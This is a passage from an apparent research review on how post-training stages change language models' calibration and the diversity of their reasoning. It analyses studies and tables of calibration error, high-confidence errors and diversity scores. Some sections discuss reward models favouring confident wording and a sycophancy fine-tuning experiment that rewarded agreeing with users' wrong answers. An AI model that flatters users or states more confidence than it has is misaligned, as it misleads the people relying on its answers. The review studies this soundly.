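They found that RLHF did no further harm to calibration, which seems to contradict the GPT-4 plots. However, their RLHF run started from Alpaca, which was already poorly calibrated, and it used LoRA, which had also limited the harm from instruction tuning. The reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of responses rather than human rankings. The result is therefore weak evidence about how RLHF affects a well-calibrated model.

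### Why a base model might be calibrated

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because a single token gives the answer. On open questions, a model can express one answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and it divides its probability among these wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. They counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right.

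This measure is agreement confidence. But because the samples come from the model's unaltered distribution, the share that give a particular answer also estimates the total probability of all wordings of that answer, which makes it a form of likelihood confidence that doesn't depend on phrasing.

Pretraining rewards the right next token, and nothing in it asks for calibration over meanings. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the loss. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability c on a set of questions and is right on a fraction a of them. The part of its expected loss that depends on c is

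−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c),

which is lowest when c = a. If the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, this part is about 0.696. Scaling down every wording of the top answer until they total 60% lowers it to 0.673. The relative probabilities of the wordings don't change, so the rest of the loss stays the same, and the model has gained something for free.

A loss is called proper if the true probabilities minimize it on average. The next-token loss of pretraining and SFT is proper, while the objectives of RLHF, DPO and RLVR are not. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if scaling the top answer's probability up or down, by an amount that depends only on the confidence, cannot lower the model's expected loss.

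Applying this theorem to real models requires assuming that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and the paper has only partial theoretical support for this assumption. Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, it must start shifting probabilities at the first token. This requires some estimate, before the model has written anything, of how likely it is to answer "Paris". It doesn't require information about whether "Paris" is right.

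### Over 650 evaluations

In theory, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training on rewards or preferences can break calibration because the loss is no longer proper. Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, even in a base model, because the model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will reach. These last two predictions are weaker than the first, since the theory allows calibration to fail but doesn't imply that it must fail or in which direction.

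Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five examples showing the model whether to answer in a word, in a sentence or, for mathematics, after a chain of reasoning.

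Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can still be well calibrated, because it only has to spread its samples over many answers when it is likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues had found that larger base models were mostly better calibrated, but they measured calibration on single tokens. The post-trained models were often miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

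The most informative comparison is between Mistral-7B and two models trained from it, one with SFT and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT models were much better. The theory predicts this pattern, since DPO is the only stage that doesn't use a proper loss. The pattern also matches the optimum at a small β, which turns a modest preference into near-certainty. But these models come from only one lineage, and the stages also differ in data and training length.

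SFT is fairly harmless here, but Zhu and colleagues found that it damaged LLaMA-7B's calibration, even though both studies used the same kind of loss. The theory concerns questions like those the model has trained on, and it requires a low loss on new text as well as on the training examples. Training for several epochs on a small, uniform dataset can lower the training loss while raising the loss on new text. The damage in LLaMA-7B grew with each epoch, which fits this explanation, though neither group tested it.

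In a separate, more direct test of the proposed mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter for each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the adapter succeeded, the original model was well calibrated. The adapter failed when the model reasoned step by step, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration error was high in those cases. This correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style does not prove that being able to predict its own answers makes a model calibrated. However, the adapters were trained without the correct answers, so their success did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

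### Underconfidence in base models that reason

Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on both mathematics sets because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its lead was often small. For example, if 30 of 50 samples gave the right answer to every question and the other 20 gave various wrong answers, the agreement confidence would be 60%, but the majority vote would be right 100% of the time. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

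A base model can be calibrated for single attempts and underconfident about the majority answer on the same problems. If 60% of its samples are right, a user who draws one sample will get the right answer 60% of the time, so 60% is the correct confidence for a single attempt. It is too low for the majority answer if that answer is right more often.

A rise in confidence therefore doesn't always mean overconfidence in reasoning models. If post-training raises agreement on such problems from 60% to 90%, answers become less diverse, but the majority answer becomes better calibrated and single attempts become more accurate. In the evaluations by Nakkiran and colleagues, post-trained models that reasoned were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, where the problems are harder.

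### Errors at high confidence

An average such as ECE can hide the errors that matter most to a user who accepts any answer above some confidence threshold. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works. Each model answered by choosing the most likely token at each step, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each tuned model gave at least ten times as many wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or higher as its base version did.

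| Model | High-confidence errors, base | tuned | Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong, base | tuned | ECE, base | tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

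The headline ratios, from 10.0 to 35.4, exaggerate the loss of reliability because the tuned models also gave many more correct answers at high confidence. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the number of these answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996. Users need to know how often a high-confidence answer is wrong, and that share rose by a factor of about 3 to 10, which is still a serious deterioration.

The threshold also admits answers whose total probability is well below 0.95. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Once a model has written the start of a name, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain, and they raise the average. This affects base and tuned models alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But an 11% error rate among answers above the threshold doesn't by itself prove overconfidence.

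Huang and colleagues checked several other explanations. Two annotators reviewed 500 of the high-confidence errors without knowing which model had produced them and confirmed 493 as factual errors, so faulty scoring cannot account for the counts.

The chat format is harder to rule out as a cause. Instruct models normally receive questions in a template that marks the user's turn, while base models receive plain text. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the tuned Mistral-7B made 864 high-confidence errors with a plain prompt and 1,630 with its chat template, compared with 63 for the base model. The corresponding figures were 378, 924 and 92 for Qwen3-8B, and 108, 637 and 18 for LLaMA-3-8B. About half of the increase over the base model therefore remained with the plain prompt in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and only 15% in LLaMA-3-8B, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed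 weights account for most of the overconfidence.

The plain prompt, as described, also differed from the base model's, which included two examples of short answers and an instruction to reply with only the name. Without these, a tuned model may write longer answers, which changes the average token probability. The test shows that both the weights and the prompt matter, but not how much each contributes.

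Some of the reported numbers conflict. Qwen3-8B's errors increase by a factor of 35.4 in the main comparison but 10.0 in the prompt test, although both cover the same questions. Accuracy after tuning falls by 8 to 11 points in every family in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown by dataset. If accuracy does fall, that explains part of the increase in ECE, because unchanged confidence becomes overconfidence when accuracy drops. The direction of the effect is consistent across five families and agrees with the earlier studies, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

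The high-confidence errors were also fairly stable under repeated sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, about 68% of those in Mistral-7B and 72% of those in Qwen3-8B persisted over ten samples. At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 44% and 50%. Majority voting would therefore fail to correct many of these errors, and confidence estimated from agreement among samples would also be too high for them.

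### SFT, DPO and longer training

The same measurements on Tülu 3, a series of openly documented models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, show the effect of each stage of post-training. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so length has little effect on the comparison. Wrong answers at high confidence made up 0.28% of all responses in the base model, 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. The share of high-confidence answers that were wrong was 4%, 8%, 12% and 13%, respectively. SFT and DPO each raised this share by about four percentage points, so SFT did about as much harm as DPO here, unlike in the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

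Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral lineage, but answer length confounds their comparison. The SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens and made only 13 high-confidence errors, compared with the base model's 186. Ordinary words such as "the" have many alternatives, which lowers a sentence's average token probability even when the model is fully confident in the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping samples by meaning, so their results are more informative about that lineage.

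Huang and colleagues attribute the effect of DPO to its loss function. For one pair of responses, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is always negative, so training can always lower the loss by increasing Δ.

This is compatible with the finite optimum for raters who split 60 to 40, because that optimum assumes that the data contain both verdicts in that proportion. The opposing pushes then cancel at βΔ = ln 1.5. If each pair has a single verdict, nothing in the loss pushes back, and the gap is limited by how long training lasts and how far other examples pull the shared parameters elsewhere.

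Longer training worsened calibration. Over ten epochs of DPO on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B model, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the last. High-confidence errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 by the eighth epoch, then fell to 2,137. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points over the same period, which could explain up to about a third of the rise in ECE. Ten epochs is a stress test, but the trend supports the argument for bounding the gap, as Huang and colleagues do in a modified DPO objective.

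### Confident wording

Users see a model's confidence in words such as "definitely" or "I think", and sometimes in a number, but rarely in token probabilities. Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, regardless of response quality.

A reward model could acquire this bias without anyone intending it. Raters who can't check a claim have to judge it by how it reads, and a hedged answer looks less helpful than a firm one. Even careful raters may pass on the bias if the better response in a pair is usually also the more confident one, because the reward model can then lower its loss by giving confident responses higher scores.

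The formula for the RLHF optimum shows the effect. Suppose confident wording adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of confident over hedged wording by e², or about 7.4. Take a model that always answers half of its questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, and that uses confident wording for 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Training raises these figures to 97% and 83%. The share of confidently worded answers that are right falls from 67% to 54%, although the model's answers haven't changed.

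Rewarding a model for confident wording need not change the probabilities it assigns to answers. Sahoo (2026) tests this on a small scale in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, where sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with a reward for accepting a wrong answer planted in the prompt, plus a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38).

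This result is not a collapse, despite the paper's title. It is only weak evidence that rewarding confident wording can leave confidence measured by likelihood unchanged, because the training may have been too mild. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but attributes its resistance to earlier instruction tuning. If the model had already been post-trained, the experiment compares two post-trained models.

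### Stated confidence can improve while likelihood confidence worsens

Post-training doesn't always worsen the calibration of stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the probabilities RLHF models stated in words were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The two can differ because the model generates the stated probability as further text, in response to a separate request, and that text has its own distribution.

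A hypothetical base model assigns 70% probability to its answers (its likelihood confidence) and is right 70% of the time. When asked for its confidence, it states 50% on average because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. After post-training, it is still right 70% of the time, but it assigns 95% probability to its answers and states 75% confidence. The error in its likelihood confidence has grown from 0 to 25 percentage points, while the error in its stated confidence has shrunk from 20 to 5.

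Stated confidence can be informative, and not just right on average, only if something in the model still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones after training has pushed the answer probabilities toward 1. Huang and colleagues found evidence that this distinction survives in a Mistral-7B model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to separate correct high-confidence answers from wrong ones. At layer 24 of 32, the AUROC was 0.781 before DPO and 0.786 after ten epochs of it. DPO made this model's output probabilities less reliable without erasing the internal signal, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses that signal when it states its confidence.

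## Confidence and rationale diversity measured in the same models

The calibration studies show that post-training often makes models overconfident, but they don't measure how varied the models' rationales are. Proskurina and colleagues measured both confidence and rationale diversity in the same models. In every comparison, the post-trained model was more confident than its base model and gave less varied rationales. However, larger gains in confidence did not come with larger losses of diversity.

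### Three pairs of models on three benchmarks

One study compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It attributes the differences between the versions to instruction tuning, although released instruct models have often been through preference training as well.

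The study measured confidence by choice entropy and by the probability that the model stated for its chosen answer. To obtain rationales, it added "Let's think step by step" after the question and sampled five continuations. It compared their wording using the distinct-bigram ratio and 1 − Self-BLEU, which falls when the rationales share more phrases.

Neither confidence measure is calculated from the sampled rationales, so confidence and diversity are not linked by definition, as they would be with agreement confidence. However, choice entropy describes the model before it has reasoned, and post-training can affect confidence differently at different points. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct different kinds of further training on mathematics problems. In the copy trained with reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning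 tended to be lower on problems the model went on to solve than on those it failed (an average AUROC of 0.32). After reasoning, the same model's confidence was the most useful of all for picking out correct attempts. Measuring confidence at the end of the rationale might therefore reveal a different relation to diversity.

### What changed after post-training

The table gives the base model's figure first and the instruct model's second. Accuracy, ECE and verbalized confidence are in percent.

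| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Choice entropy | Likelihood ECE | Verbalized confidence | 1 − Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 0.235 → 0.127 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 0.695 → 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 0.671 → 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 0.268 → 0.076 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 0.734 → 0.654 |
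| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 0.215 → 0.117 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 0.813 → 0.626 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 0.803 → 0.626 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 0.736 → 0.268 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 0.833 → 0.745 |
| Llama-3.1, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 0.188 → 0.173 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 0.783 → 0.720 |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.795 → 0.719 |
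| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 0.362 → 0.216 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 0.814 → 0.773 |

In all nine comparisons, choice entropy and rationale diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) fell, while verbalized confidence and likelihood ECE rose. The sizes of these changes vary widely. Self-BLEU, the average overlap between rationales, doubled from 0.187 to 0.374 for Mistral on ARC-Easy but rose only from 0.186 to 0.227 for Llama on CommonsenseQA. The nine results come from three pairs of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

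The distinct-bigram ratio fell in six comparisons and rose in three. This ratio tends to be lower for longer texts, and the instruct models wrote longer rationales on average in every comparison.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points. It rose significantly in four comparisons, by as much as 11.8 points for Mistral on CommonsenseQA, and fell significantly in one, for Qwen on the same benchmark. Proskurina and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that confidence rose without a corresponding improvement in accuracy. Some of the added confidence was justified, but the rise in likelihood ECE suggests that confidence grew by more than accuracy did. The clearest case is Qwen on MMLU, where accuracy stayed the same, choice entropy fell by more than two-thirds and the calibration error rose from 4.4 to 21.3 points.

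Verbalized confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine comparisons, mainly because the base models had been underconfident. On ARC-Easy, the Llama base model gave an average confidence of 49.2% but was right 82.2% of the time. The instruct model was right just as often and gave an average confidence of 90.4%, which reduced the calibration error from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, the Llama base model's average confidence was 16 points below its accuracy, while the instruct model's was 23 points above, and the calibration error rose.

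After post-training, Qwen's average verbalized confidence was below its accuracy by 21 points on ARC-Easy, 3 on MMLU and 44 on CommonsenseQA, yet its rationales became more alike on all three benchmarks. A model can therefore lose rationale diversity without its verbalized confidence becoming too high, even if its likelihood confidence is.

### How far the calibration results hold up elsewhere

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides a partial check on the calibration results, though it does not measure diversity. The paper compares six base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with their instruct versions on MMLU. With the same plain prompt for both versions, the instruct models were 3.7 points more accurate on average, and their likelihood ECE was 13.1 points higher. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another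 2.7 points. Proskurina and colleagues don't mention using a template, so their figures may understate the miscalibration that users would encounter.

The results for verbalized confidence seem to conflict, but the studies asked about different answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that calibration worsened in all six pairs, asked about each of the four options in turn. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in any answer it sees and chooses correctly 75% of the time. Its confidence is 15 points too high on the answers it chose, but 65 points too high over all the options, because only one option in four is right. Post-training could therefore improve the calibration of a model's confidence in its own answers while making it overconfident across all the options.

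Verbalized confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the model's turn rather than the user's, verbalized confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average.

Likelihood and verbalized confidence both tend to rise after post-training, but neither predicts the other well. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between them of 0.26 in base models and almost exactly zero in instruct models, where both are often near their maximum. Any link between confidence and diversity therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of confidence.

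### Do larger gains in confidence go with larger losses of diversity?

If growing certainty narrowed a model's reasoning, diversity should fall most where certainty grew most. Proskurina and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two changes, but a reader can calculate it from their nine pairs of averages. The fall in 1 − Self-BLEU has a correlation of about 0.10 with the fall in choice entropy, 0.16 with the rise in likelihood ECE, and −0.45 with the rise in verbalized confidence.

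These correlations are very uncertain. The nine points come from three models and three benchmarks, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The negative figure for verbalized confidence largely reflects differences between Llama and Mistral. Llama's verbalized confidence rose by more than 40 points on every benchmark, while its diversity fell only moderately. Mistral lost the most diversity on ARC-Easy and MMLU, where its base model's confidence was already high and had little room to rise.

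Some individual cases are hard to reconcile with a simple link between confidence and diversity. Llama's choice entropy fell by only 0.015 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.146 on CommonsenseQA, but its 1 − Self-BLEU fell more on ARC-Easy, by 0.063. Mistral lost the least diversity on CommonsenseQA, where its entropy fell the most, by 0.468.

Proskurina and colleagues also counted how many questions showed each combination of rising or falling entropy and diversity, which is a better test than comparing averages. On CommonsenseQA, both choice entropy and 1 − Self-BLEU fell on 69% of questions for Qwen, 78% for Mistral and 55% for Llama, and this combination was also the most common on the other two benchmarks. When diversity was measured by the distinct-bigram ratio instead, the most common result for Mistral and Llama on CommonsenseQA was lower entropy with higher diversity. Proskurina and colleagues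 conclude that the direction of the association depends on the model and the measure.

But the share of questions on which both fell doesn't measure an association, because entropy and 1 − Self-BLEU each fell on most questions and would often have fallen together even if they were unrelated. If lower entropy goes with lower diversity, diversity should have fallen more often when the model became surer of its answer than when it became less sure. The table shows whether it did, based on the published percentages, for the five comparisons in which entropy rose on at least 10% of questions. In the other four, entropy rose on fewer than 6%.

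| Model and benchmark | Questions on which entropy rose | Diversity fell, where entropy fell | Diversity fell, where entropy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ARC-Easy | 13% | 75% | 72% |
| Mistral, ARC-Easy | 10% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1, ARC-Easy | 38% | 73% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1, MMLU | 16% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 19% | 68% | 65% |

Diversity fell about as often on questions where the model had become less confident as on questions where it had become more confident. A general change in how the model writes would explain this better than a loss of alternatives on the questions where it has become certain. However, the counts ignore the size of each change, and five rationales per question give only a noisy estimate of diversity, so a weak link between confidence and diversity could go undetected.

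A common cause could also make confidence and diversity move together on average even if they were unrelated on individual questions. Proskurina and colleagues compared finished models without altering confidence, so their data can't show how rationales would change if only confidence changed. Testing that would require an experiment that holds confidence down during training.

### The same answer at the same length

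Instruct models sometimes choose different answers from their base models, and they write longer rationales. Either difference could change how much the rationales overlap. Proskurina and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on CommonsenseQA, using only questions on which both versions chose the same answer. They kept only the rationales that supported that answer and used equal numbers from each version. They also paired the rationales by length and cut the longer one in each pair to the length of the shorter.

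| Model | Questions, out of 1,200 | Fall in 1 − Self-BLEU, all questions | Fall with the control | Change in distinct-bigram ratio with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1,104 | 0.080 | 0.036 | −0.001 |
| Mistral | 904 | 0.088 | 0.069 | +0.050 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1,065 | 0.041 | 0.012 | +0.053 |

The drop in 1 − Self-BLEU was about 20% smaller for Mistral, 55% smaller for Qwen and 70% smaller for Llama than in the uncontrolled comparison, but it remained significant in all three. The remaining drop is among rationales for the same answer, and being certain of an answer does not limit how varied the rationales for it can be. The distinct-bigram ratio was higher for all three models than in the uncontrolled comparison, as expected if length had been lowering it.

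Proskurina and colleagues take this control as confirmation that confidence and rationale diversity capture distinct effects of instruction tuning. It supports only the narrower conclusion that different answers and longer texts don't explain the whole loss of diversity. The control doesn't compare questions with large and small changes in confidence. It also changes several things at once, so it can't separate the shrinkage due to length from the shrinkage due to the choice of answers. There is no equivalent control for ARC-Easy or MMLU.

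### Wording, meaning and correctness

Self-BLEU measures shared wording, which is a poor indicator of shared methods. In the perfume example, all five of the instruct model's rationales explain diffusion by a difference in concentration and then dismiss the other options. One of the base model's five begins by eliminating the alternatives, while the other four make much the same argument as the instruct model's. 1 − Self-BLEU would fall if the one different method disappeared or if the rationales repeated more stock phrases, so a lower score doesn't distinguish between the two.

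Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, extended the comparison to meaning and to longer reasoning. They collected 26,040 reasoning traces from models in the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Nemotron-3 families, sampling up to 32 responses per problem on difficult mathematics problems. For each problem they computed one Vendi score from the words and word pairs in the responses and another from embeddings. The base models had higher Vendi scores than their instruct versions in all three families, and the gap was widest for Nemotron and narrowest for Qwen. The narrowing therefore extends beyond short multiple-choice rationales and exact wording. However, embeddings don't reliably identify methods either, and Choraria and colleagues didn't measure confidence in answers.

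Choraria and colleagues also scored correct and incorrect responses separately. In the base models, the incorrect responses were more varied than the correct ones, while in the instruct models they differed little in diversity. Some of the diversity that disappears after post-training may therefore be variety among incorrect responses. But the Vendi score can't exceed the number of texts in a set, so the gap could also arise if a model gave more incorrect responses than correct ones. They don't describe a correction for this.

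### Other studies of uncertainty and diversity

Nobody seems to have replicated the combined measurement by Proskurina and colleagues yet. The closest studies measure uncertainty over tokens instead of confidence in an answer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and relates the average entropy per token to the diversity of meaning among a model's outputs. Higher token entropy was associated with more diverse meanings in both versions, but the slope was about three times as steep after fine-tuning (2.01, compared with 0.69 before).

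One explanation is that much of a base model's randomness affects only its phrasing, while an instruct model's remaining randomness more often changes the content. If so, two models with equal token entropy can differ greatly in how varied their outputs are. The positive relation between token entropy and output diversity is unsurprising, since a model that draws its tokens more randomly will usually write more varied texts, and it doesn't show that certainty about an answer narrows the reasoning.

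Better calibration can also come with less diversity. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether the entropy of a model's own text matches its loss on human text. It concludes that all current methods for correcting a mismatch reduce diversity, but gives theoretical evidence that this trade-off is avoidable.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured token entropy and the variety of short answers in the same models, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers per question and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. In one lineage, average token entropy was 1.175 nats for the Mistral-7B base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01.

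Liu concludes that DPO collapses the diversity of responses while preserving most of the token entropy. These averages suggest the opposite, since the DPO model kept 86% of the base model's groups but only 66% of its token entropy. Liu bases the claim of collapse on the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group, which rose only from 0% to 4%. However, the count of groups can't capture all the variety of a very diverse model, because it is capped at ten per question.

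The drop was much larger for Qwen3-14B, from 9.26 groups in the base model to 3.58 in the instruct model. But Liu limited these answers to 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, the instruct model averaged 3.02 groups at 40 tokens, 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Answers that start alike can diverge later, so a short limit can make a model look more uniform than it is. This could also affect the results of Proskurina and colleagues, who stopped each rationale at 100 tokens. The perfume rationales they print are about 80 words long, close to that limit.

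In the Tülu 3 series, which Liu also tested, the average number of groups was 9.46 in the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. The difference between the base and final models was not significant (p = 0.43). Huang and colleagues found that the same training stages raised the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong from 4% to 13%. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different questions and Liu ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, but it suggests that a model can become much more overconfident while its short answers remain about as varied.

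## Diversity traced through the stages of post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished instruct version shows the total loss of diversity but not which stage caused it. Developers of some open models release checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage, so researchers can measure diversity step by step. Studies of these checkpoints find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often removes the most diversity, though the amount depends on the training data. They also find that part of the lost diversity was only wrong answers.

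### The dispute over RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF on summarization and instruction following, starting from two base models. The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were significantly less varied on a range of measures. This comparison doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

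O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguished the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of the texts it generates. In models from a controlled fine-tuning setup, SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. The stage that looks most harmful may therefore depend on which kind of variety is measured.

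The same distinction came up in a 2023 forum discussion. An earlier post had reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 tended to answer 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and had linked this to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, without RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared the model with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model didn't favor 97, and on another prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three.

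The post argued that the KL penalty in RLHF should keep a model's entropy near the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. This argument is weak when the penalty's coefficient, β, is small, since a 60% preference can then become near-certainty. The evidence was also thin, as it came from a few prompts and mostly concerned the choice of a single number.

One commenter objected that a loss of diversity may not show up in next-token entropy. A model may have many ways to phrase each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole texts, which the post's author had already tried, but the embeddings available at the time placed similar completions far apart.

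### Three branches of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of responses from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three checkpoints from the Think branch, three from the Instruct branch and six RL-Zero models. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about values. The table shows how much the mean cosine distance between response embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

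| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct had the same three kinds of training, but Think lost nearly all of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Think's examples came from only two teacher models, and a student that closely copies two similar teachers will be about as uniform as they are. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

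The two branches are not independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint after its own SFT. Diversity in that checkpoint was 62% below the base model's, and training on the Instruct data raised it to 38% below. SFT therefore reduced diversity in the first case and partly restored it in the second, as expected from a loss that rewards copying the data. The comparison can't establish that the number of teachers caused the difference, because the Instruct data also lacked reasoning traces and included function calls. Each branch is also a single training run at one model size.

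DPO may have removed little diversity from Think because less was left to remove. Its effect on Instruct varied widely between tasks. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, DPO removed another 63% of the base model's diversity, but on GSM8K it increased diversity by 21%.

The RL stage then reversed this increase on GSM8K with a loss of 37%, which accounts for more than half of Instruct's average loss at that stage. The mean distance among correct responses to these problems fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. Olmo 3's developers used policy-gradient training without a KL penalty, which can produce this pattern by favouring correct solutions that are already common. In the Think branch, however, the same method left the distance among correct responses almost unchanged, at about 0.05.

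The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but RL also changed them much less. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model and 93% for Think. This result doesn't show that RL could have raised a base model to Think's accuracy while preserving its diversity.

These losses are probably slight underestimates, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average diversity was 0.37 instead of 0.32.

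The study didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether overconfidence appeared at the same stages as the loss of diversity. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration remained much better after SFT than after DPO, whereas Think lost most of its diversity at SFT. This is only weak evidence that overconfidence and uniformity can arise at different stages, because the models and training data also differ. Measuring calibration at each Olmo 3 checkpoint would be a more direct test.

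### More varied wording with more uniform meaning

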